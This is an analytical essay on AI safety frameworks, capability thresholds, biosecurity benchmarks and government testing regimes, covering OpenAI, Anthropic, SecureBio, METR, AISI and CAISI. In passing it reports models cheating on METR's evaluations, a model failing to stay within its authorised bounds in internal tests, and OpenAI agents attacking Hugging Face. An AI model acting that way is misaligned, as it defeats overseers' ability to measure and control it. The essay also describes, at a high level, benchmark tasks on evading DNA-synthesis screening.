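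The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but argued that this doesn't relieve OpenAI of responsibility, and quoted the old Critical level in reply.

OpenAI can reasonably exclude ordinary propaganda, which may never cause harm on the scale its framework addresses. The exclusion is much harder to justify for a model at the old Critical level, which could talk almost anyone into almost anything and would be dangerous under most definitions of severe harm. Removing the persuasion category also removed the threshold that would have identified such a model. OpenAI wrote the definition of severe harm too, so it both set the test for including a category and decided the result. Google DeepMind kept harmful manipulation on its list, which suggests that a framework for severe risks can cover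 it.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, thought the revision explained more clearly how evaluations and safeguards fit together. But he noted that OpenAI generally didn't say how confident it had to be that a safeguard would work, and he concluded that the framework wasn't much of a commitment. He was particularly worried about the cyber thresholds.

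### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy paired each level of capability with a set of required safeguards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the central promise was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still barred the company from deploying or storing a model unless the model was far enough from the thresholds or the stronger safeguards were in place.

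The company had already loosened some of the policy's details. After the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) recorded several lapses on its policy page, including a round of evaluations completed three days late and a set of tests that wasn't designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. The revised policy of October 2024 doubled the interval between evaluations from three months to six and dropped the numerical margin. Anthropic explained that frequent deadlines had led to rushed testing and that nobody could yet predict the margin reliably. Those are good reasons, but in both cases the company relaxed a rule it had just failed to meet.

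Version 3.0, in February 2026, changed the policy's basic logic by separating what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it couldn't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together, and that if a careful company paused while others kept going, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

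The new policy still contains two promises to delay, and both apply to models that Anthropic calls highly capable:

- Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- It will delay if all its closest competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them.

Neither promise covers a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not oblige it to do so.

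The policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3 among his complaints about Anthropic, saying the company had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't give adequate assurance about risk. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with a list of costly choices the company had made, including aggressive filtering of biological content and a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these choices were expensive.

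The disagreement is partly about what a pledge is for. A record of sacrifices is evidence that Anthropic's current leaders take risk seriously. But outsiders could rely on the old pledge in advance, and competitors could match it. Whether Anthropic was right to drop it depends on whether pausing alone would have made matters worse. Nobody has tested that, because Anthropic never had to pause under the old pledge.

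The timing of the rewrite looks suspicious because Anthropic relaxed its rules as its models approached one of its thresholds. Two weeks earlier, it had announced that its newest model didn't cross the threshold for automated AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Anthropic may have been trying to escape its promise to pause, but the timing also fits its own explanation, since a company would have little reason to reconsider such a promise until it might soon have to keep it.

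### A threshold that is hard to pin down

Anthropic's automated-research threshold leaves much room for judgement even though it contains numbers. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress runs, or Anthropic expects it to run, at twice its normal pace, plausibly because AI is automating a substantial part of the research. Gains in AI multiply from year to year, so a year at double speed squares the normal annual gain, for example from the equivalent of a 9-fold increase in scale to an 81-fold increase.

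Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February 2026. In April it specified that it meant the pace of progress, not researchers' productivity. On 8 July it added that the threshold would not be met if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. It reasoned that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, and a steady pace gives no sign of that. The company acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to apply.

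A dispute over the measurement soon followed. Zinner (2026) recounts in the newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR reviewed the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate.

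On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that that model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but outsiders can't check the one in the prospectus, which is more important. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from communicating forecasts for future models. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

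The episode is evidence that companies do not always find themselves below their own thresholds. Anthropic declared the threshold met while it was preparing to sell shares, and before its measurements had clearly shown a doubling. It was also warning prospective investors of a risk, so its safety policy may not have been the only reason for the disclosure.

### When a framework has held a company back

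OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence that a list can constrain the developer that wrote it. OpenAI gave its first public warning in August 2026, one day after concluding that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating and within days of the evaluations that prompted it. On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level, and it then restricted the model's cyber functions.

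Under the Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The designation therefore affected OpenAI's internal work as well as its customers. The safeguards included new monitoring, which added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

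OpenAI had published the framework more than a year earlier, before it knew which model would reach the top level or what the restrictions would cost. That makes it more likely that the threshold influenced the decision, rather than just describing a choice OpenAI had already made. Cyber was also the domain whose thresholds had worried Stein-Perlman. But OpenAI judged the results itself, and its own agents' attack on Hugging Face in July had given it other reasons for caution. It also announced a rewrite of the framework the same month Astra approached the threshold. The Astra case shows that OpenAI applied its rule once, under heavy public scrutiny, and still released the model in a restricted form.

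OpenAI went further with GPT-6.1 Astra and held back the whole model. In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had shelved a public release planned for October after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. On 18 November, OpenAI was still citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. By then the company had introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its intended use, and it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release.

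Internal tests can therefore stop a commercially valuable release. However, the reported problem was the model's behavior, not its capabilities, so the case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI's list of dangerous capabilities is binding. It is better evidence for the company's wider safety process, much of which the public can't see. Outsiders also hear mainly about the models a company chooses to hold back, and have no comparable record of the worrying results it accepted.

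Anthropic announced a delay of its own on 30 November. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the same announcement as a pause in general release. A release pause keeps a finished model from the public, whereas a training delay postpones building one.

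The delay came twenty days after Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met, so the two may be connected. Amodei presented the delay as a proactive step towards a higher standard of safety and said no incident had prompted it. He noted that six weeks is substantial when the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay weakens the argument that a company can't slow down on its own, although six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised.

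When Anthropic went public earlier that month, Amodei had said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe (quoted in Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). That statement is closer to the old pledge than anything in the current policy, which includes no such commitment for when the race with other developers is close.

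OpenAI's leaders have since proposed shared capability limits for the whole industry, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Each company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit. OpenAI argues that this would remove the disadvantage of being careful, which Anthropic gave as its reason for dropping the pledge to pause. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits.

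It also leaves the measurement largely with the developers. OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that it is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published figures for its own models to help establish a common measure, but nobody outside the company can verify them because it calculated them with internal code.

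## Lists from researchers, non-profits and industry bodies

Developers write their own thresholds but borrow many of their tests. Epoch AI's 2025 review of eight developers, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that automatically graded benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biology evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Outside groups had built the three most common benchmarks, and no law required the companies to use them.

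Borrowing a test saves a developer work, because writing hundreds of hard virology questions takes specialists. Once one company publishes its score in a system card, competitors can compare their own scores with it. As Epoch AI points out, benchmarks are the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison between companies and over time. After a few releases, a developer that drops the test can no longer measure new models against its earlier ones, so it has a reason to keep running the test even if it doubts the test's value.

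### How ABC-Bench reached the system cards

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is a set of three biology tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work through several steps. Most of its builders work at SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Massachusetts that also tests models before release. They thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and unnamed "collaborator organizations" for funding.

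Companies were using the tasks well before this paper appeared. Liu and colleagues cite four system cards from 2025, one from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, that refer to "Fragment Design", "Screening Evasion" or "Liquid Handling Robot". The cards use the tasks' names, so a reader could easily miss that the tests have a common origin.

The tasks cover part of a route to obtaining a hazardous DNA sequence. An attacker might order the sequence in pieces from a commercial supplier, but suppliers screen orders for dangerous material, and someone would still have to join the pieces in a laboratory. The table shows the tasks that SecureBio derived from these obstacles, with average scores out of 1 for human biologists and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

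| Task | What the model has to do | Biologists | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment Design | Divide a sequence into pieces that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| Screening Evasion | Disguise the pieces so that screening doesn't recognise them | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Liquid Handling Robot | Write a program that makes a laboratory robot join the pieces | 0.20 | 1.00 |

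The builders also wanted tasks that software could grade, to test each new model quickly and get reproducible scores. They acknowledge that the three resulting tasks are largely coding problems and cover only part of the route. They checked one task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote programs for a robot, a person loaded them and passed back any error messages, and the DNA assembled correctly in all three attempts.

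The human scores come from 175 hours of work by biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. Each task's average covers 9 to 13 valid submissions, so fees for the whole baseline totaled about $7,000.

Every model that answered a task beat the median biologist on it. The comparison probably overstates the models' advantage, because biologists normally design DNA with dedicated software rather than by writing Python. Some of the biologists lost marks for programming mistakes. They also worked from an older version of the instructions than the models did.

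SecureBio can write a test without a developer's permission, but it sometimes needs the developer's help to get a result. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at Screening Evasion, so they have no score. To measure what these models can do, SecureBio needs versions without the safeguards, which only the developers can supply. OpenAI supplied one for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. That version got the highest score yet on SecureBio's screening task, using a known method that would be inconvenient for a real attacker.

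Companies that adopt an evaluation take on some obligations, but these mainly protect the test. SecureBio forbids companies from training on its evaluations, gives them only summary scores, and reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. The company decides what score should cause concern and what should happen next.

Anthropic sets its own thresholds for SecureBio's screening task in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. Even the "low concern" level requires a model to meet all five grading criteria for all ten pathogens in the test, using at least one method. Mythos 5.1 met all five for one pathogen. Liu and colleagues give partial credit and compare a model's average score with the experts' average, so a model can beat the experts on SecureBio's scoring and still fall far below Anthropic's lowest level of concern.

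Anthropic also says in the card that it intends to drop the task. It doubts that the scores show whether a design would work biologically, since the automatic marking may reject valid approaches and pass designs that wouldn't produce a functional virus. If Anthropic is right, it should drop the task. But it could make that decision alone, because using the task in earlier cards had never committed it to keep doing so.

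### The Virology Capabilities Test and METR's suite

SecureBio also built the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Models taking the test troubleshoot laboratory procedures, often from images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities. Epoch AI considers the test substantially more informative than the other two common biology benchmarks because it covers practical know-how that people rarely write down.

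This test also appears under several names. Anthropic lists it as multimodal virology, and Google DeepMind has reported it under its former name, VMQA. OpenAI set a threshold of 31% on 322 virology questions that appear to be the same test. Anthropic treats a score as notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. If the tests are the same, a model that scored 25% would have counted as a warning at Anthropic but not at OpenAI. Leading models now score above 50%, which exceeds both thresholds.

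A regulator may soon use the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio has announced that it belongs to a consortium, led by the non-profit FAR.AI, that won a European Commission contract for technical assistance on AI safety. Part of the work, over three years, is to build the test into the Commission's assessment framework.

METR's task suite has had a similar influence on how people judge autonomy. METR times skilled people on software and research tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. This "time horizon" is easy to understand and to plot across models, and readers have come to expect it with a major release. METR cannot demand access to models, so the only pressure on developers to take part is that they would have to explain a refusal.

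An expectation of this kind can get a model tested, but it can't ensure that the test works. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) reports that METR published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 and warned that it didn't consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Celia Ford, a journalist at the publication Transformer, attributed the difficulty to the model's cheating. This leaves a gap where the suite was supposed to help, because people would particularly want to measure the autonomy of a model that cheats on its tests.

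### Lists that set priorities

Other outside groups have published lists of what evaluators should look for but left others to design the tests. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) reviewed what twelve AI developers had disclosed by March 2024 and found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published biological thresholds specific enough to describe. The researchers, most of them at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, argued that evaluators could build on biologists' decades of work identifying experiments too dangerous to leave unsupervised.

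They took seven categories of research that US policy already singled out and asked how AI might help with each. The categories include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it evade immunity, extending the range of species it infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. Among these, they gave priority to whatever could cause a pandemic in people or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants. They believed that evaluating every possible biological misuse would be infeasible and would sacrifice too much research.

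The list names capabilities rather than particular pathogens. Pannu and colleagues concede that a list of pathogens is easier to follow, because an organism is either on it or not. But they argue that modern biotechnology moves parts between organisms, so a list of known pathogens can miss a new danger and give false reassurance. Their argument is convincing for models that design new organisms, but less so for a model that helps a novice make a known virus, because the evaluator has to choose a virus to ask about. Anthropic's marks for the screening task count pathogens for much the same reason.

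A later journal version, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues), concentrates on models trained on biological data such as genetic sequences. The researchers judged that scientists had by then fully demonstrated only one of the AI capabilities on the list, generating virus variants that evade immunity. They call the entries generic and ask governments and developers to turn them into standard tests with thresholds and responses fixed in advance. In a separate *Nature* article, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks*, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues (2024) urged governments to decide faster which risks deserve most attention.

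It is hard to say how much the list has influenced tests. The list includes designing sequences that evade DNA screening, which is also an ABC-Bench task. But Liu and colleagues don't cite the list, so the overlap may only show that biosecurity specialists worry about similar things.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, took a more descriptive approach. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined in 2024, and the member companies pay for it. Its taxonomy of biosafety evaluations sorts tests by method into benchmarks, red-team exercises (in which people try to get harmful help from a model) and controlled studies of human performance. It also sorts them by subject into general scientific knowledge, scientific reasoning, hazardous knowledge and the automation of laboratory processes. Hazardous knowledge is divided into six stages,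 from having the idea for a weapon to amplifying the effects of an attack.

The taxonomy doesn't rank these subjects or set a pass mark, so a company could accept all of it without changing any of its tests. Anyone can still compare a developer's tests with the six stages to see which stages they miss. The Forum said it would next map threat models onto the taxonomy to find such gaps. Experts from its member firms supplied much of the input, and developers had produced nine of the 18 published evaluations in the taxonomy's appendix, so the categories largely reflect what the companies were already doing. The Frontier Model Forum's companion *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers covers how to report such evaluations.

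### Attempts at a shared standard in 2026

Because many versions of the same tests are in use, several groups have tried to make the results comparable. In 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed a standard for what developers report about capability tests. In June 2026, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* extended the effort to safeguards. Many developers now concede that their models may be dangerous without safeguards, so more depends on whether the safeguards work.

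GovAI's researchers found no agreed way to judge that. They made seven recommendations:

- Developers should report safeguard performance on shared benchmarks, including how often the safeguards block harmless questions.
- They should also standardise how they report the ease of bypassing the safeguards and what the model does afterwards.
- They should report on each major way of offering a model, since one model may have different protections on different platforms.
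- They should specify how protections tighten as a model becomes more helpful to an attacker, even within one capability level.
- They should explain how they reassess protections after new findings.
- Vetted researchers should get access to more capable versions.
- Where a developer relaxes a model's restrictions for those researchers, it should add other oversight.

The report hasn't gone through formal peer review, and it represents its authors' views, not GovAI's. It only sketches its proposed "safeguard levels", which would combine several measures into one rating.

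A candidate for the shared benchmark appeared the following month. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) wrote 542 questions for *BioTIER*, another SecureBio project, and sorted them into those a model should not answer for any ordinary user, those suitable for verified scientists, and harmless biology questions it should always answer. They hope developers will adopt it as a minimum, so that an attacker can't get from one company's model what another company's model refuses to give. SecureBio found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the harmless questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones. The best models refuse over 90%, but there is no agreed standard by which 66% is too low.

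The effort with the widest geographic reach is a working group that NTI convened with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, with technical input from SecureBio. Its participants come from organisations in China, the EU, the UK and the US that evaluate models' biological capabilities. These organisations have developed their methods with little contact with one another, and their findings about the same model can look contradictory. Sometimes this is only because one evaluator set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and another to "max", and not every evaluator reports the setting.

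The group plans a common template for reporting results, a taxonomy that builds on existing ones such as the Forum's, and an agenda for further research. It also plans an exercise in which participants take the same finding and decide what it implies for a release. If they disagree, the organisers will try to establish whether they read the evidence differently, assumed different attackers or applied different thresholds. The exercise could be the most useful of these projects, because a shared test does little good if one evaluator treats a score as grounds for restricting a model and another ignores it.

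The group will not certify models, audit safety frameworks or make release decisions. It doesn't publish its membership, and members may not attribute remarks to one another outside the meetings. That secrecy probably makes it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to talk frankly, but outsiders can't tell whether the developers of the models under discussion are represented. Participants may discuss only information that is already lawfully public. Since developers keep the details of many biology tests private, the group will have to compare those tests using brief descriptions in system cards.

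SecureBio is involved in nearly all of these efforts. Its staff wrote ABC-Bench and BioTIER, helped build the Virology Capabilities Test, wrote the reporting standard with McCaslin, and advise NTI's group. This overlap makes a common approach more likely, but anything SecureBio overlooks could be missing from several supposedly separate efforts.

### When an adopted benchmark wears out

A benchmark saturates when models score so well on it that it can no longer distinguish between them. Epoch AI found in 2025 that most public biology benchmarks had saturated quickly, including LAB-Bench, a test of research skills from the non-profit FutureHouse. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 still lists part of LAB-Bench among its biology evaluations, but the card for Mythos 5.1 does not. ABC-Bench is also becoming saturated. When the paper introducing it came out, at least one model already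 had full marks on two of the three tasks.

A test can stop being useful well before any model scores 100%. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than twice the experts' average, and another five points would not change how Anthropic treats the model. Small differences between models are also unreliable. On Anthropic's updated version of the test, Claude Mythos 5 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 55%, but on the older version Opus 5 scored 59% and Mythos 5 scored 56%.

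Saturation can also work against the developer, because a company whose models score highly can no longer cite a low score as reassurance. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, a decision Epoch AI considered largely justified. Anthropic has since treated its most capable models as if they had reached its first biology threshold. It says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. For the first biology threshold, a saturated benchmark therefore does little harm as long as the safeguards work.

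The loss matters more for the next threshold, which is whether a model could replace the few world-leading specialists needed to develop a novel weapon. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran two automated tests developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, but its verdict depended heavily on experts who tried the model. Their ratings varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 4, one of the three chemistry experts gave the model's help a 0, while the other two found it comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist.

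An outside assessment of the card, *Review of the CB risk determination*, accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the model fell short of the threshold but objects to the evidence behind it. The reviewers estimate that fewer than ten experts may have taken part. They also found that Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for this threshold since May 2026 and had disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy evaluations are fully saturated and that the company now relies on impressions, with no sign of a remedy.

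Nobody is obliged to supply a harder test. Anthropic can commission one, as it did with Dyno, or rely on its own panel. SecureBio has written one, World-Class Bio, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have. GPT-5.6 Sol has already scored 68% on it, about nine points more than the model before it and more than any human expert SecureBio tested. NTI's group intends to identify capabilities that current tests miss and suggest who is well placed to work on them, but it can't assign the work or pay for it.

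## Lists from government testing institutes and security agencies

Governments can pay for new tests when old ones are no longer useful, and their testers can use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that non-profits never see. The British and American testing institutes write their own task lists, but they have no power to make a company hand over an unreleased model, so they need the developer's consent to test the models that matter most.

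A government testing institute can test some models without the developer's consent. It can download GLM-5.2, or buy access to a model already on sale, and publish what it finds. But it needs the developer's help to test a model with the safeguards switched off, or before release, when the results can still affect the decision to release it.

### The UK institute

The British government set up AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no basis in an Act of Parliament, so ministers could redirect or close it. AISI chose its own domains in 2024 and included the manipulation of people's beliefs alongside weapons and cyber offence.

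Developers let AISI test unreleased models under voluntary agreements. In return, they get specialist testing and can tell customers that a government has examined the model. A company that dislikes AISI's tasks can withhold its next model, so AISI has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies it depends on. AISI did report in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had completed an entire simulated network attack, but this report is only weak evidence of independence, because Anthropic was already restricting the model to selected partners over its cyber abilities.

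AISI publishes success rates, describes how it ran the tests and interprets the results, but the developer decides whether to release the model.

### What CAISI's agreements provide

The American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that its main work, evaluating frontier models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, stayed much the same.

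CAISI signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, including versions with reduced safeguards, and test them in classified environments. Experts from other agencies contribute through the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which the Commerce Department formed in November 2024 with members from the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments. A nuclear laboratory or a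 military cyber unit can therefore suggest what to test without negotiating its own access to each model.

CAISI chooses the tasks, but the White House strongly influences which domains they cover. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to lead evaluations related to national security. An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which dangers deserve attention. But the list can change with the administration, and developers have already had to renegotiate once.

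The count of 40 evaluations is evidence that companies let CAISI run its tests, but it doesn't show which models did badly or whether any developer changed its plans as a result.

### A centre without a permanent director

In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to direct CAISI, and removed him after four days. He had given up his Anthropic equity for the job. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

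In June, the administration also told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while officials carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. CAISI did put its name to the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI that summer, but that model came from a Chinese company, so the report did not embarrass any American developer.

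In the autumn, after Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the centre was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget.

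Congress could make CAISI, which writes the tests, harder to redirect by establishing it in law. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would do this and authorise the centre's funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. Developers could still refuse the tests unless the law also included a power to demand access.

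### The executive order of June 2026, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. By then, models such as Claude Mythos could find and exploit serious software flaws without human guidance. Most of the order concerns cyber defence, including a clearinghouse for software flaws and quicker protection of government systems. Section 3 contains the provisions on frontier models.

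| Clause | What it provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | A classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, and a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) designates a "covered frontier model" | The tasks, the pass mark, and whether the developer learns the result |
| 3(b)(i) | A voluntary way for developers to find out whether a model under development qualifies | Whether officials can judge an unreleased model without the developer's help |
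| 3(b)(ii) | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners | Any minimum period, and what happens if officials find a problem |
| 3(b)(iii) | Joint selection of the trusted partners who get early access | How officials and developers choose them |
| 3(c) | A statement that the section authorises no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits | Restrictions under other legal powers |

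The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. The ability to help someone make a pathogen wouldn't make a model a covered frontier model, so biological and chemical testing stays under CAISI's voluntary agreements. The order doesn't name CAISI. NIST's director consults on developing the process but isn't among the officials the NSA director must consult before designating a model. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST.

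The designation itself isn't voluntary. Breaking Defense (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, as complaining that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" and that a developer can opt out only of the later step of handing over access. He is right about the text, which lets officials share assessments "as appropriate" and gives developers no right they could enforce in court. In practice, the NSA would struggle to benchmark an unreleased closed model that the developer refused to provide. A reluctant company is more exposed once its model is on sale, when early access no longer matters.

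The label also has few formal consequences. A designated model becomes eligible for the early-access programme, and the order encourages agencies to make such models available for defending hospitals, banks and utilities. The order does not require the developer to add safeguards or delay a release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still take part. Officials had earlier considered a 90-day review.

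Clause 3(c) stops officials from treating Section 3 as the legal basis for a licence, but it doesn't ban licensing or remove any power they have under other laws.

### What happened to the framework

Officials had 60 days to finish the benchmark and the framework. On 3 August the White House confirmed that it had completed the framework on time, but it wouldn't describe the contents, name anyone who had read it, or give a start date (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Officials briefed companies the next day. Three sources told Axios that there was no plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

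The order had asked officials to design the framework with developers, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had still not seen the details on the morning of the briefing. The framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way, so CAISI's existing agreements may have served as the model.

The White House framework for testing AI models was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when the policy analyst Adam Conner wrote about it for Lawfare. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists basic points that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and who may read it.

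There is also no public list of the companies that joined. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those that reviewed the framework with officials in August, according to a Fortune newsletter by Nolan (2026), but a company can attend a briefing without joining. The order doesn't require the NSA to announce designations, so the absence of a public one doesn't mean that no model has crossed the threshold.

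Some observers doubt that a company could refuse in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary in name only. A legal commentary, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*, argues more cautiously that developers who stay out risk national security scrutiny and reputational damage, so participation may become close to mandatory.

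Two events in June support them. The government briefly barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the Brennan Center (2026) considers a possible preview of how the order will work. Then on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) interprets such moves as a shift towards controlling releases.

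These cases are good evidence that the government can restrict a model without a licensing law, but much weaker evidence that a task list was responsible. Both happened more than a month before officials finished the framework, and nobody outside the process knows what tests, if any, informed them. A company may have very little freedom to refuse the government even when the government's benchmark plays no part in the decision.

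### The earlier duty to report

For a little over a year, US law required companies developing the largest models to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures and the results of their safety tests. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, imposed this duty under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government demand information from industry. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, until the Commerce Department set a different limit.

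NIST was to write guidance on how companies should test. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or copy or spread itself. The government named these four areas, but the order didn't require any particular test, so a developer that had run few tests had little to report.

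Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Under his own 2026 order, the government writes the cyber test, which Biden's order left largely to companies, but no longer requires anyone to submit results. Biden's order identified the models it covered by computing power, which a developer can calculate before training begins. The NSA's threshold is based on capability, which is a closer measure of danger because a smaller model may be better at hacking than a larger one. However, officials have to test a model to know whether it qualifies.

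Neither order met all three practical tests of a binding list, which are whether companies must run the tasks, report the results and act on them. Biden's order required companies only to report results to the government, not to the public, while Trump's requires no one to do any of the three.

### What a secret list gains and loses

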